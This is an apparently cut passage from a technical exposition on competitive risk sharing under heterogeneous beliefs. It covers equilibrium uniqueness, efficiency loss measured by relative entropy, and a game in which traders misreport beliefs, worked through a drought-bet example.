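*Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (He and Treich, 2017) proves that, when all traders have the same wealth and utility function, only logarithmic utility makes the price equal the average belief whatever the beliefs are. It also shows that, if beliefs are spread symmetrically around their mean, the price lies closer to one half than the mean does when twice absolute risk aversion, −2u″/u′, is less than absolute prudence, −u‴/u″. When it is greater, the price lies further from one half than the mean does. These two quantities are equal for logarithmic utility. For exponential utility, risk aversion itself equals prudence, so twice risk aversion is greater and the price is further from one half than the mean, as 0.62 is. With square-root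 utility, Anna and Ben would trade at about 0.58.

The price therefore reflects the traders' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, so it is not purely a pooled forecast. *When cooperation is beneficial to all agents* (2026) identifies a case in which the existence of a mutually beneficial exchange depends on beliefs alone. The condition is that the expected payoffs of some exchange, each calculated under the recipient's own belief, add up to more than zero. Anna and Ben's bet meets this condition. If Anna buys one claim on A from Ben, she expects to receive 0.8 and he expects to pay 0.4, so both expect to profit at any price in between. Because both start with sure wealth, a small enough bet adds almost no risk, however cautious they are.

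### Several equilibria

A higher price normally reduces demand for a security, but it also leaves the buyer poorer. If being poorer makes him more willing to take risk, he may want more of the security as its price rises, and supply can then equal demand at more than one price.

He and Treich give an example with two traders who have utility −(1 − w)² and wealth of one half each. One thinks the event has a probability of 0.1, the other 0.9. The market clears at prices of 0.235, 0.5 and 0.764. The optimist buys about 0.62 claims at a price of 0.235 but 0.80 at 0.5. All three equilibria are efficient. The optimist prefers the lowest price and the pessimist the highest, and the theory does not determine which equilibrium occurs. Anyone measuring the waste in another market against the competitive outcome would therefore have to specify which equilibrium they mean.

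Quadratic utility describes people poorly because it makes them more averse to risk as they grow richer. He and Treich show that the equilibrium price is unique if absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, as Arrow expected it to. Their proof covers two states and traders with the same utility function and the same riskless wealth, so it doesn't guarantee uniqueness when traders differ in these respects, as farmers and banks do.

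### When a group acts like one trader

Exponential traders together behave like a single trader, and Wilson asked which other groups do. In Borch's condition, μ can depend on both the state and the total wealth to be shared. The group behaves like a single trader if μ is the product of a function of total wealth alone, which serves as the group's marginal utility, and a function of the state alone, which serves as its belief.

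Two logarithmic traders pass the test. With equal weights, Anna and Ben act like one logarithmic trader who gives A a probability of 0.6. But if one member has logarithmic utility and the other has square-root utility, μ does not split in this way, and the probabilities the pair appears to use depend on how much money is at stake.

Wilson's theorem was that a group with different beliefs acts like one person if, and only if, each member's share in every state is a linear function of the total. Exponential and logarithmic traders both share this way. Amershi and Stoeckenius found a counterexample to the "only if". In it, two logarithmic members disagree, and a third member, with square-root utility, has a belief equal to the pooled belief of the other two. The first two act like one person who agrees with the third, so the split between the pair and the third member depends only on the total.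 The whole group therefore acts like one person, even though that split is not linear.

The exception depends on a coincidence of beliefs. Amershi and Stoeckenius later proved that a group must use linear sharing if it is to act like one person whatever its members believe. In practice, treating a market as a single trader with a single belief therefore requires something close to Wilson's original condition.

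### How holdings move with total wealth

When traders share a belief, the probabilities cancel out of Borch's condition, so w_i u_i′(x_i(s)) is equal across traders in each state. If one state has more total wealth than another, someone must hold more in the richer state, and his marginal utility is lower there. Everyone else's must then be lower too, so everyone holds more. Economists call holdings that rise and fall together in this way comonotonic.

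The result does not depend on expected utility. *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (Lauzier, Lin and colleagues, 2024) uses a general theorem that any division of a risk can be replaced by a comonotonic one in which each share has the same mean as before and is no riskier. Every risk-averse trader who judges a payoff by its probability distribution likes the replacement at least as much as the original. If the total is the same in all states, so is each trader's holding after the replacement. Boonen, Ghossoub and colleagues (2026) call this a no-betting allocation and study what happens to it when one trader weights probabilities instead of using them unchanged.

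The argument fails when people disagree because they no longer assign the same distribution to a payoff. Anna and Ben's total is 2 with or without a drought, but she holds more without one and he holds more with one. Ben's holding can also rise when the total falls. Suppose a drought destroys a fifth of their combined wealth, leaving 1.6. In the efficient allocation with equal weights, Ben has 0.67 without the drought and 1.2 with it.

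### Traders who use risk measures

Banks and insurers often care about the capital that regulators require, which depends on measures of possible loss. The Value-at-Risk at level α is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds with probability at most α. The Expected Shortfall at level α is the average of the Value-at-Risk over all levels from zero to α, which is roughly the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. If a trader has a 1 percent chance of losing €100,000 and otherwise loses nothing, the Value-at-Risk at 5 percent is zero and the Expected Shortfall at 5 percent is €20,000.

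In *Quantile-based risk sharing with heterogeneous beliefs*, Embrechts, Liu and colleagues let each trader minimise one of these measures under his own belief, as firms do when they use internal models. For Expected Shortfall, they prove that an allocation is efficient exactly when it is an equilibrium for some initial risks, and that the price is unique.

Suppose that Anna and Ben together lose €100,000 in a drought and the same in a flood. Anna gives drought a 1 percent chance and flood 4 percent, while Ben gives drought 4 percent and flood 1 percent. Both use Expected Shortfall at level α = 5 percent. If they split every loss equally, each has an Expected Shortfall of €50,000. If Anna takes the whole drought loss and Ben the whole flood loss, each has an Expected Shortfall of €20,000. In this efficient arrangement, each bears the loss that he or she thinks less likely, and they never lose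 together. A drought security costs 20 cents, which is Anna's probability of drought divided by α, and a flood security costs the same because Ben also gives flood a 1 percent chance.

An efficient allocation exists if some pricing measure gives no event a probability above p_i/α_i for any trader, where p_i is his own probability of the event and α_i is his Expected Shortfall level. Unlike expected-utility traders, Expected Shortfall traders can sometimes reach equilibrium even if one of them thinks an event is impossible. But the price is not always informative. Anna and Ben each think both kinds of weather are more than 5 percent likely, so their Expected Shortfall is the loss in the worse outcome, and they would not make their original bet. Because they have no total risk to share, they would be content not to trade at any price between zero and one. The uniqueness result requires some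 variation in the total loss.

With Value-at-Risk, there is no equilibrium. Anna's Value-at-Risk at 5 percent excludes losses from a drought that she thinks has a 1 percent chance, so she would sell unlimited drought securities at any positive price. Embrechts and colleagues show that traders have the same incentive under any pricing measure, so none has a best position. The risk measure is the cause, since the proof holds whether or not traders agree. Adding some Expected Shortfall traders does not restore an equilibrium. Limiting each trader to a part of the total loss does restore one when beliefs are common, but all prices in it are zero.

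### Risk seekers and several dates

Experiments often find that people seek risk when they face losses, and researchers have recently studied what happens to the competitive model if some traders behave this way. Two risk seekers with €100,000 each would rather toss a coin for the combined €200,000 than keep what they have, even though they agree on the odds. Unless something stops them, they will keep raising the stakes.

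Lauzier and colleagues therefore rule out negative holdings and assume that traders share one belief and can use a random device such as a coin. Every efficient allocation among risk seekers is then winner-take-all, and each one is an equilibrium for some endowments. The price of a euro in a state, divided by the state's probability, is higher when total wealth is higher, whereas among risk-averse traders it is lower. It is not known in general whether an equilibrium exists in markets with both risk seekers and risk-averse traders. If total wealth is the same in every state, there is no equilibrium in which at least two traders of each type hold something.

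Ghossoub, Ren and Wang (2025), in *Optimal Allocations with Distortion Risk Measures and Mixed Risk Attitudes*, drop the lower limit and give an exact condition for two traders to have an efficient allocation. Their traders reweight a common set of probabilities before calculating an average loss. If one trader pays €1 when an event happens and the other pays €1 when it doesn't, their two perceived losses must add up to at least €1, and this must hold for every event. Otherwise the pair could reduce their perceived risk without limit by betting on that event. Two risk seekers always fail the condition. When a risk-averse trader and a risk seeker meet the condition, having the risk seeker take all the risk is efficient.

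Adding dates creates a problem even for exponential traders. Tam, Ghossoub and Pesenti (2026), in *Dynamic Pareto Optima in Multi-Period Pure-Exchange Economies*, consider traders who value a sure sum at face value whenever it arrives. Efficiency judged only at the start then determines each trader's total over time but not when he receives it. Paying Ben €10,000 next year is as good as paying him the same sum the year after. They propose that an allocation should also be efficient when judged at every later date, and construct such allocations backwards from the last one. They do not derive equilibrium prices, so the competitive benchmark still lacks a counterpart to this stricter standard.

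### Which features are general

| Feature of the exponential benchmark | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| The equilibrium is efficient | Expected utility in general, and Expected Shortfall |
| There is exactly one equilibrium | Exponential utility; elsewhere only under further conditions |
| The group acts like one trader | Also logarithmic utility and other cases of linear sharing |
| Price is a geometric mean of beliefs | Exponential utility |
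| Sure side payments leave the risky trades unchanged | Exponential utility and other cash-invariant preferences |
| A hedger trades like a speculator with another belief | Exponential utility |

The last feature depends on being able to write Ben's marginal utility at endowment plus trade as a term in the endowment times a term in the trade. Otherwise, his endowment can't be absorbed into his belief. Among risk-averse traders, only those with exponential utility meet this condition.

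The side payments matter more when the equilibrium is used as a benchmark. When Ben gave Anna €50,000 under logarithmic utility, the total gain from trade fell by €3,500, although both outcomes were efficient. A difference between two totals of certainty equivalents can therefore reflect the distribution of wealth, and it measures waste alone only when preferences are cash-invariant.

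## Why the equilibrium serves as a measure of efficiency

Anna and Ben together gain €18,400 in the competitive equilibrium of their bet. No other trade between them produces a larger total gain, and under exponential utility every efficient trade produces the same total. Economists can therefore measure the inefficiency of any other outcome by how far its total gain falls below €18,400.

### The largest total gain

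The argument that each trader's competitive deal is the best he can afford also limits what he could gain from a more expensive one. As Anthropelos and Kardaras show, for any deal C_i,

U_i(C_i) − U_i(C_i*) ≤ E_Q*[C_i]

The right-hand side is the price of C_i. Now add up this inequality over all the traders. If the deals clear the market, they sum to zero in every state, so their prices also sum to zero, and

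Σ U_i(C_i) ≤ Σ U_i(C_i*)

So the competitive deals C_i* have the largest total certainty equivalent of all market-clearing trades. Other market-clearing trades C_i reach the same total only if each C_i differs from C_i* by a fixed amount of cash.

An outcome with the largest total certainty equivalent must be efficient, because nobody can gain unless someone else loses. The converse holds because traders can make side payments. Suppose the total in some outcome is €1,000 below the maximum. The traders could switch to the competitive deals and use sure payments to restore everyone's previous certainty equivalent. They could then all gain by dividing the remaining €1,000, so the original outcome was inefficient. *Optimal risk sharing for law invariant monetary utility functions* (Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi, 2007) proves that efficiency and a maximal total are equivalent for two traders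 with cash-invariant preferences, and Ogaku gives a proof for any number of traders.

### Dividing the gain

Every efficient allocation therefore consists of the competitive deals plus side payments that sum to zero. In Anna and Ben's case, she always buys 89,600 claims that pay out if there is no drought, and only the amount she pays can vary. For neither to end up worse off than without trading, the price per claim must be between 51 and 72 cents. At 51 cents Anna gets almost the whole €18,400, and at 72 cents Ben does.

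Jouini and colleagues point out that this splits the problem into two independent steps. The traders first find the deal with the largest total, then choose a payment that both will accept. Efficiency depends only on the first step.

Filipović and Kupper (2008), in *Equilibrium Prices for Monetary Utility Functions*, show that the competitive division of the gain is in the core, which means that no group of traders could do better by trading only among themselves. Suppose Clara, a second fund manager with the same belief and risk tolerance as Anna, joins the market. The largest possible total gain rises to €23,900. If the three split it equally, Anna and Ben would receive €15,900 between them, but they could get €18,400 by trading without Clara. In the competitive equilibrium they receive €20,400, so they have no reason to exclude her. With only two traders, the core contains every division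 that leaves neither worse off than without trading, so it does not distinguish the competitive price of 62 cents from a price of 55.

### The efficiency loss

The efficiency loss of an outcome is the total of the certainty equivalents in the competitive equilibrium minus their total in that outcome. The table shows this loss for each number of claims that Anna buys from Ben. The middle columns show what one more claim would be worth to each of them after the trade.

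| Claims Anna buys | Worth of one more claim to Anna | Worth of one more claim to Ben | Total gain | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 cents | 40 cents | €0 | €18,400 |
| 50,000 | 71 cents | 52 cents | €14,700 | €3,700 |
| 89,600 | 62 cents | 62 cents | €18,400 | €0 |
| 130,000 | 52 cents | 71 cents | €14,600 | €3,800 |

The table omits the price because it doesn't affect the totals. If Anna buys 50,000 claims at 60 cents, she gains €7,800 and Ben gains €6,900. At 70 cents, she gains €2,800 and he gains €11,900. An inefficient outcome can therefore leave one trader better off than the competitive equilibrium, in which Ben would gain €9,800.

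If Anna and Ben trade 50,000 claims, which is 56 percent of the competitive quantity, they get 80 percent of the gain. The first claims add the most because Anna's and Ben's valuations start 40 cents apart, and the gap narrows to 18 cents by the 50,000th claim. Trading volume therefore falls by a larger percentage than efficiency does.

Some economists report the percentage instead of the difference. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026), for example, studies markets in which a seller with private information quotes the price, and derives a lower bound on the fraction of the greatest possible gains that such a market attains in any equilibrium. A percentage makes markets of different sizes easier to compare, but it doesn't show how much money is at stake.

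### Disagreement at the margin

The valuations in the middle columns determine the loss exactly. Let Q_i be the prices at which trader i, once he holds the deal C_i, would not want to change his position. They are the marginal values from the derivation of the equilibrium:

q_i(s) = p_i(s) exp(−C_i(s)/δ_i) / E_i[exp(−C_i/δ_i)]

The denominator equals exp(−U_i(C_i)/δ_i), by the definition of the certainty equivalent. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

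C_i = U_i(C_i) + δ_i log(p_i/q_i)

The same equation holds for the competitive deal C_i*, with q* in place of q_i. Subtracting one from the other eliminates the trader's belief:

C_i − C_i* = U_i(C_i) − U_i(C_i*) + δ_i log(q*/q_i)

Now take the expectation under Q*. The competitive deal has a price of zero, and the expectation of log(q*/q_i) is the relative entropy H(Q*|Q_i), so

U_i(C_i) − U_i(C_i*) = E_Q*[C_i] − δ_i H(Q*|Q_i)

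The first term on the right is what the trader's deal would cost at competitive prices. It is positive if he traded on better terms than those prices. When Ben sells 50,000 claims at 70 cents instead of the competitive 62, the term is €4,000. Subtracting his second term, €1,900, leaves him €2,100 better off than in the competitive equilibrium.

Across all the traders, the first terms sum to zero, because what one trader gains from a good price another loses. This leaves

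efficiency loss = Σ δ_i H(Q*|Q_i)

For the trade of 50,000 claims, Anna's term is about €1,800 and Ben's €1,900, which add up to the €3,700 in the table.

Anthropelos and Kardaras derive this formula for the Nash equilibrium of a game in which traders choose what beliefs to report. But the steps above require only that the deals sum to zero in every state and that each has a finite certainty equivalent and a finite price under Q*. The formula therefore holds however the traders arrived at their deals, whether through negotiation, a badly designed auction or random choice. If nobody trades, each Q_i is the trader's own adjusted belief P_i, and the loss is Σ δ_i H(Q*|P_i), which is the whole competitive gain.

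If a broker takes a €1,000 fee from the deal, the traders' positions no longer sum to zero, and their loss is €1,000 more than the formula gives. The fee is waste only if the broker's gain doesn't count.

An allocation is inefficient if Anna and Ben still disagree after trading about what one more claim is worth. In the competitive equilibrium they agree that it is worth 62 cents, even though they still disagree about the chance of a drought. At 50,000 claims, Anna values another at 71 cents and Ben at 52, so both would gain if he sold her one at any price in between. At 130,000 claims they have traded too much, and both would gain if she sold some back.

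### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The efficiency loss is only meaningful if the benchmark and the outcome have the same traders, with the same endowments, risk tolerances and beliefs. Clara's arrival raises the largest possible gain by €5,500. Comparing a deal between Anna and Ben with a competitive market that included her would wrongly count that €5,500 as a loss caused by their bargaining. The right benchmark for their deal is the competitive equilibrium between Anna and Ben alone, even though two traders are unlikely to take prices as given.

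Efficiency is measured by the beliefs traders hold, which may differ from the ones they declare. Suppose Anna thinks the chance of no drought is 80 percent but says 70, and Ben thinks it is 40 percent but says 46. If they apply the competitive formulas to their declared beliefs, they trade about 50,000 claims. An observer who believed them would find no loss of efficiency, but by their actual beliefs the loss is €3,700. This measure doesn't settle whether gains should count when at least one of the beliefs must be wrong.

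The traders must also have the same securities available in both cases. *The Effect of Market Power on Risk-Sharing* (Anthropelos, 2012) shows that price-taking traders also lose when securities are missing, unless combinations of the existing ones can reproduce the deals they would ideally make. The paper assumes that traders share a belief and value a payoff at its mean minus a multiple of its variance. Its formulas imply that trading a single security gives them a share of the full gain equal to the square of the security's correlation with the ideal deal. If Ben can trade only a regional rainfall index whose correlation with the ideal deal is 0.8, he and Anna get 64 percent of the gain even when neither uses market power. Comparing their actual trade in the index with a complete market would wrongly attribute the other 36 percent to strategic behaviour.

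In that case, the appropriate benchmark is the competitive equilibrium in the index alone. Filipović and Kupper's results cover such markets, provided the traders can also exchange sure payments. The equilibrium then maximises the total gain over all trades in the available securities.

Limits on the size of trades affect the benchmark in the same way. Ogaku lets traders divide a loss between them but excludes side bets, so no one can profit from the loss or bear more than all of it. When Ben hedges his crop and also bets on a drought, he buys 158,900 drought securities, more than enough to cover his possible loss. Under Ogaku's rule he can pass on at most the whole loss, and the largest total gain is about €1,000 lower. That €1,000 counts as waste only if the benchmark leaves out the rule.

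### Adding up money under other preferences

According to Filipović and Kupper, exponential utility and risk neutrality are the only cash-invariant expected-utility preferences. For all others, the sum of the certainty equivalents also depends on the distribution of wealth, so an inefficient outcome can have a higher sum than an efficient one.

Suppose that Anna and Ben have logarithmic utility and €100,000 each, and that she buys 50,000 claims at 60 cents each. This is inefficient, because both would gain from trading more, up to 83,300 claims. Their certainty equivalents add up to €214,800. If Ben instead gives Anna €50,000 and they then trade to the competitive equilibrium, the outcome is efficient, but the total is lower, at €214,500. An economist can still show that Anna and Ben missed gains from trade in the first case, but the size of the loss in euros depends on which efficient allocation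 is used as the benchmark.

*Efficiency in Pure-Exchange Economies with Risk-Averse Monetary Utilities* (2024) applies the same method outside expected utility, maximising the sum to find efficient allocations for a class of cash-invariant preferences that includes Expected Shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. However, the best trade may not be unique. *Risk sharing, measuring variability, and distortion riskmetrics* (2023) gives a condition under which several optimal allocations differ by more than sure payments. For example, if Anna and Ben have the same belief and use Expected Shortfall at the same level, she can take a tenth of his crop loss or half of it without changing the total. The largest total is still unique, so the efficiency loss is well defined, but the benchmark no longer determines who should bear the risk.

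The total can also serve as a benchmark when no equilibrium exists. Filipović and Kupper prove that if the largest attainable total is finite, there are prices at which traders can come as close as they like to an equilibrium. If the total is infinite, as when two risk-neutral traders disagree, it cannot serve as a benchmark.

### A standard and a forecast

The competitive equilibrium can be a good standard for judging a market even if it poorly predicts what happens there. The €18,400 follows from Anna's and Ben's beliefs, endowments and risk tolerances, and would be the same however they behaved. They can reach it by taking prices as given, but Ogaku describes a procedure in which traders who act strategically also reach the largest total.

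The equilibrium works as a forecast only if traders ignore their influence on prices. Anthropelos argues that models that assume this overestimate efficiency, and repeats the complaint of the economists Hellwig and Kyle that such traders would have to behave "schizophrenically". Anthropelos and Kardaras also consider price-taking unreasonable in most practical risk sharing, yet they use the competitive equilibrium to measure efficiency. They can consistently do both, because a standard that every market met could not show which markets are more efficient.

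The competitive equilibrium predicts the strategic outcome better as markets grow. In Anthropelos's model, the difference between the two disappears as the number of traders increases without limit. In a small market, a shortfall in efficiency shows that all the traders could be better off, but not that anyone knows how to achieve this. Ogaku's procedure, for instance, works if the participants know one another's preferences and beliefs and commit to the rules in advance. Two banks that keep their models of the same loans secret from each other would not meet the first condition.

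## A game in which traders choose which beliefs to report

If Anna and Ben both report their true beliefs and apply the competitive formulas, Anna buys 89,600 claims on no drought at 62 cents each. Now suppose Ben is honest but Anna, who believes the chance of no drought is 80 percent, reports 68 percent. The formulas then give her 58,600 claims at 54.5 cents each, and her gain, measured by her true belief, rises from €8,600 to €11,900. Ben has the same kind of incentive to misreport. Anthropelos and Kardaras modelled this as a game and worked out what traders report when they all act on this incentive.

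### The rules

Each trader i has a true belief P_i, already adjusted for his endowment, and declares a reported belief R_i. He may report any probabilities he likes, as long as he agrees with the others about which events are possible. The traders have promised to treat the reports as true and to apply the competitive sharing rule to them. The pricing measure Q is therefore the geometric mean of the reports, weighted by risk tolerance, and trader i receives

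C_i = δ_i log(dR_i/dQ) + δ_i H(Q|R_i)

He values this deal by his true belief. Everyone knows the risk tolerances, and the traders trade only once.

Each trader's strategy is the belief they report. In a Nash equilibrium, each report is a best reply to the others, meaning that no trader gains by changing only their own report.

Bankers negotiate over contracts and prices and seldom exchange probability distributions, but Anthropelos and Kardaras argue that the two are equivalent. Given a pricing measure and a set of zero-price securities that clear the market, exactly one set of reported beliefs produces them, provided a technical condition on very large payoffs holds. A reported belief can therefore represent a proposed contract and its price. In an early version of their work, presented in 2013, traders misreported their endowments instead. Under exponential utility the mathematics is the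 same, because beliefs and endowments both enter through the adjusted probabilities.

### How reasonable the set-up is

Anthropelos and Kardaras give several reasons for modelling risk sharing this way. A deal between a few parties has no social planner to make them tell the truth. Institutions often save negotiating time by signing standardised contracts, such as those for asset-backed securities and credit derivatives, and adjusting them to agreed inputs. The competitive rule is a natural choice because it shares risk efficiently under whatever beliefs the traders submit. Traders misreport their beliefs rather than their portfolios because institutions have a fair idea of one another's portfolios, but nobody can prove that a stated opinion is insincere.

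Some real markets apply the competitive rule to reports that traders choose strategically. *On the Efficiency of the Walrasian Mechanism* studies a procedure that collects traders' stated demands and finds the prices that would clear the market if those demands were true. The daily opening of the New York Stock Exchange and the London call market for copper and gold work similarly. Traders in such markets commonly understate their demand.

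Traders would still be tempted to misreport their beliefs under a different efficient rule. *On the Manipulability of Efficient Exchange Rules* (Tierney, 2016) recalls the well-known result that no efficient trading rule makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the others do. The choice of rule may also matter less than it seems. *The Manipulability of Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (Thomson, 1984) finds that all the rules in a broad class, called monotonic, become essentially equivalent to the competitive rule once people manipulate them.

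The argument from standardised contracts is weaker, because Anthropelos and Kardaras do not show that the parties enter their own probabilities into the contract templates that banks reuse.

The lack of a planner is also a weaker explanation than it appears for why the traders miss part of the gain, because they have already committed themselves to a rule and could commit to a better one. If they know one another's preferences and beliefs, Ogaku's procedure would secure the whole gain. Once Anna and Ben have played the reporting game, both would gain by trading more. Anthropelos and Kardaras reply that a larger trade would not be a Nash equilibrium. That is true of a game with one round, but two people who can see a further gain for both would normally negotiate again. The model fits best where the parties make one set of offers and then can't easily reopen the deal.

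### The best response

With two states, a reported belief amounts to a demand curve. If Ben reports a probability r_1 for no drought, the sharing rule commits him to selling Anna x claims at the price q that satisfies

log-odds of q = log-odds of r_1 + x/δ_1

Anna can pick any point on this curve by choosing her own report. Buying more pushes up the price, and she pays the higher price on all her claims, including those she would have bought anyway. One more claim therefore costs her

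q + x q(1 − q)/δ_1

The second term reflects her price impact, the change in price that a trader's own order causes.

When Ben truthfully reports 40 percent, Anna's best choice is x = 0.586, in units of €100,000, at a price of 0.545. One more claim would cost her 0.545 + 0.586 × 0.248 = 0.690. Its value to her has log-odds of 1.386 − 0.586 = 0.800, which also corresponds to 0.690, so she has no reason to buy more. To get this deal she must report 68.3 percent.

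The same reasoning works for any number of traders and states. To trader i, the others look like a single trader whose risk tolerance is their total, δ_-i, and whose belief is the weighted geometric mean of their reports, r_-i. If his deal pays C_i(s) in state s, prices must be proportional to r_-i(s) exp(C_i(s)/δ_-i). So each euro he adds in a state makes that state dearer and the others cheaper. Taking this into account, one more euro in state s costs him q(s)(1 + C_i(s)/δ_-i), and he chooses his report so that this equals its worth to him:

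p_i(s) exp(−C_i(s)/δ_i) / E_i[exp(−C_i/δ_i)] = q(s) (1 + C_i(s)/δ_-i)

Substituting the expression for prices and taking logarithms gives the security he wants:

C_i/δ_i + λ_-i log(1 + C_i/δ_-i) = k_i + λ_-i log(p_i/r_-i)

Here λ_-i is the others' share of total risk tolerance, and k_i is constant across states. If the trader reported his beliefs honestly, the equation would be the same except for a different constant and no second term on the left. The second term makes his position grow more slowly as the disagreement widens.

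For any k_i, exactly one payoff in each state solves the equation, because the left side always increases with C_i. Anthropelos and Kardaras prove that exactly one value of k_i gives the security a price of zero, which leaves one candidate for the best response. A solution to such an equation is not always a maximum. The usual way to prove that it is one is to show that the trader's certainty equivalent is a concave function of his report, but they could not establish whether it is, so they compared the candidate with every other possible report and showed that none does better. The best response therefore exists and is unique.

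The logarithm in the equation also limits the trader's losses, because it is defined only if C_i > −δ_-i in every state. Suppose Anna sells Ben payments due in a drought. Each further euro she promises lowers the price she gets for all the others. Once her net loss in a drought reached Ben's risk tolerance of €100,000, promising more would bring in no extra money, so she stops before that point, however unlikely she thinks a drought is.

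### Why traders understate the states that pay them

Under the sharing rule, trader i's report must be proportional to q(s) exp(C_i(s)/δ_i). Combining this with the equality between cost and worth gives

dR_i/dP_i ∝ 1/(1 + C_i/δ_-i)

The trader divides his true probability for each state by 1 + C_i/δ_-i and rescales the results to add up to one. The divisor is above one in states where he receives money, so he gives those states less relative weight than he does in his true beliefs, and gives more to the states where he pays.

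Traders misreport for the same reason that a buyer hides his enthusiasm. Anna wants claims that pay if there is no drought. The more confident she says she is that there will be no drought, the more claims the rule gives her and the more it charges for each. If she understates her confidence, she gives up some claims worth only slightly more to her than their price, and she pays less for the rest. She reports honestly only if her deal pays zero in every state, so anyone who trades misreports.

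Hedgers behave in the same way, although the original account of the game can obscure this. Anthropelos and Kardaras observe that traders put more weight on bad outcomes for their own portfolios than they believe is warranted. In their simulated example, two traders agree on the probabilities but hold different normally distributed risks. When one of them responds strategically, his report exaggerates the downside of his own risk and understates the downside of his partner's. But the report includes the adjustment for his endowment, which would tilt it this way even if he were honest, and the strategic part tilts it in the opposite direction.

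Ben is hedging his crop, and he and Anna agree that the chance of drought is 20 percent. His honest report, adjusted for the crop, would be 50 percent, but in the Nash equilibrium he reports 42 percent. Anna knows about the crop, so she can remove the adjustment and see that he is claiming a 15 percent chance of drought. Anna, who is selling him the cover, claims 27 percent. Because Ben understates the risk and Anna overstates it, he buys cover for a quarter of his loss instead of half.

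### The conditions for a Nash equilibrium

When every trader responds in this way, the reporting rule must hold for all of them at once. To state the result briefly, write K for the weighted average of the logarithms in their reporting rules:

K(s) = λ_0 log(1 + C_0(s)/δ_-0) + λ_1 log(1 + C_1(s)/δ_-1) + …

The main theorem of Anthropelos and Kardaras is that a pricing measure Q and securities C_i form a Nash equilibrium exactly when they meet the following conditions, in which stars mark the competitive values:

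- In every state, C_i > −δ_-i and C_i + δ_i log(1 + C_i/δ_-i) = z_i + C_i* + δ_i K, where the z_i are sure amounts of cash that sum to zero.
- The price of each state is proportional to q*(s) exp(−K(s)).
- Every C_i has a price of zero under Q.

The geometric mean of the reports gives the condition on prices. Each report is the trader's true probability divided by 1 + C_i/δ_-i, so the mean, before rescaling, is the competitive price multiplied by exp(−K). The equation for the securities follows from the sharing rule, which makes C_i equal to δ_i log(r_i/q) plus a constant. Substituting the expressions for r_i and q, and replacing δ_i log(p_i/q*) with C_i* up to another constant, gives the equation above.

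The theorem makes the search for an equilibrium much smaller. A reported belief is a whole probability distribution, which covers infinitely many states for a quantity such as rainfall. But once the z_i are known, the first condition determines every security, and the second then determines the prices. We therefore only need to find the z_i for which the securities cost nothing. Since the z_i sum to zero, a market with n + 1 traders requires a search over only n numbers. The search region is also limited, because z_i can't fall below minus the trader's gain in the competitive equilibrium.

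For two traders, C_1 = −C_0, and the first condition simplifies to

C_0 + (δ_0δ_1/δ) log[(1 + C_0/δ_1)/(1 − C_0/δ_0)] = z_0 + C_0*

### The equilibrium between Anna and Ben

Return to the bet in which Ben has no crop. Both risk tolerances are 1, so the equation becomes

C_0 + ½ log[(1 + C_0)/(1 − C_0)] = z_0 + C_0*

Anna's competitive deal C_0* pays 0.340 if there is no drought and −0.556 if there is. The unknown z_0 must lie between −0.086 and 0.098, the limits set by the two traders' competitive gains. For each trial value, one solves the equation separately in the two states, then computes the state prices and the price of the resulting deal. If the deal's price is positive, z_0 is too high. The correct value is 0.0033, or about €330.

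| | No drought | Drought |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive deal plus z_0 | 0.344 | −0.552 |
| Anna's deal in the Nash equilibrium, C_0 | 0.171 | −0.273 |
| ½ log[(1 + C_0)/(1 − C_0)] | 0.173 | −0.280 |
| Sum of the last two rows | 0.344 | −0.552 |

Differences in the last digit are again due to rounding. Anna has bought 0.171 + 0.273 = 0.444 claims, or 44,400 instead of 89,600.

In this case, the price factor exp(−K) is 1/√(1 − C_0²). Multiplying the competitive prices of 0.620 and 0.380 by their factors gives 0.629 and 0.395. Rescaled to sum to 1, the prices are 0.615 for a claim on no drought and 0.385 for a claim on a drought. Anna's deal then costs 0.615 × 0.171 − 0.385 × 0.273 = 0, as it should.

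The reporting rule gives the beliefs that produce this outcome. For Anna, the weights are 0.8/1.171 = 0.683 and 0.2/0.727 = 0.275, so she reports a probability of 0.713 for no drought. For Ben, they are 0.4/0.829 = 0.482 and 0.6/1.273 = 0.471, so he reports 0.506, even though he believes a drought is more likely than not. Under the sharing rule, these reports produce the same trade. Their log-odds are 0.910 and 0.023, so half the difference is 0.444 and the average is 0.467, which corresponds to a price of 0.615.

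Trade falls by about half, but the price moves by only half a cent, because Anna and Ben shade their reports in opposite directions and the effects on the price almost cancel. In the mean-variance model of Anthropelos, where traders report their endowments, the effects cancel exactly if the traders are equally risk-averse. If their risk tolerances differ, the effects need not cancel, and the price can move in one trader's favour.

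The quantity is close to half the competitive one because the deal is small relative to both risk tolerances. In that case, the logarithmic term in the two-trader equation is approximately C_0, so the left side is about 2C_0 and each trader gets roughly half of their competitive deal, whatever the two risk tolerances are. More competition weakens the effect. If Clara, who has the same belief and risk tolerance as Anna, joins the game, there is an equilibrium in which Ben sells the two women 80,300 claims, about two-thirds of the 119,500 he would sell if all three took prices as given. This agrees with a result of Anthropelos for equally risk-averse traders with mean-variance preferences and a fixed list of securities, where strategic behaviour reduces trade by exactly 1/n when there are n traders.

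Anna and Ben can misreport their beliefs without fooling each other. After the deal, Anna knows Ben's report and what he receives in each state, so she can reverse the reporting rule to find his true belief. Multiplying 0.506 by 0.829 and 0.494 by 1.273, then rescaling the products to sum to 1, gives 0.4 and 0.6. Anthropelos and Kardaras therefore do not assume that beliefs are private. In their account, traders misreport because there are few of them and each can move the price. The reports work like auction bids, which everyone expects to be lower than the most the bidder would pay.

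Anthropelos and Kardaras compare the responses to a negotiation that ends at the equilibrium. The table shows one such negotiation. Anna and Ben first report their true beliefs, then take turns choosing the best response to each other's latest report.

| | Anna's report of no drought | Ben's report of no drought | Price | Claims traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 80.0% | 40.0% | 62.0 cents | 89,600 |
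| Anna revises | 68.3% | 40.0% | 54.5 cents | 58,600 |
| Ben revises | 68.3% | 49.5% | 59.2 cents | 39,300 |
| Anna revises again | 71.0% | 49.5% | 60.8 cents | 45,800 |
| Ben revises again | 71.0% | 50.5% | 61.2 cents | 43,800 |
| Nash equilibrium | 71.3% | 50.6% | 61.5 cents | 44,400 |

Here they get close within two rounds. Anna's first revision goes too far, because Ben has not yet started to hold back himself, and she later raises her report from 68.3 to 71.0 percent. The theorem does not guarantee that such negotiations converge.

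### Existence and uniqueness

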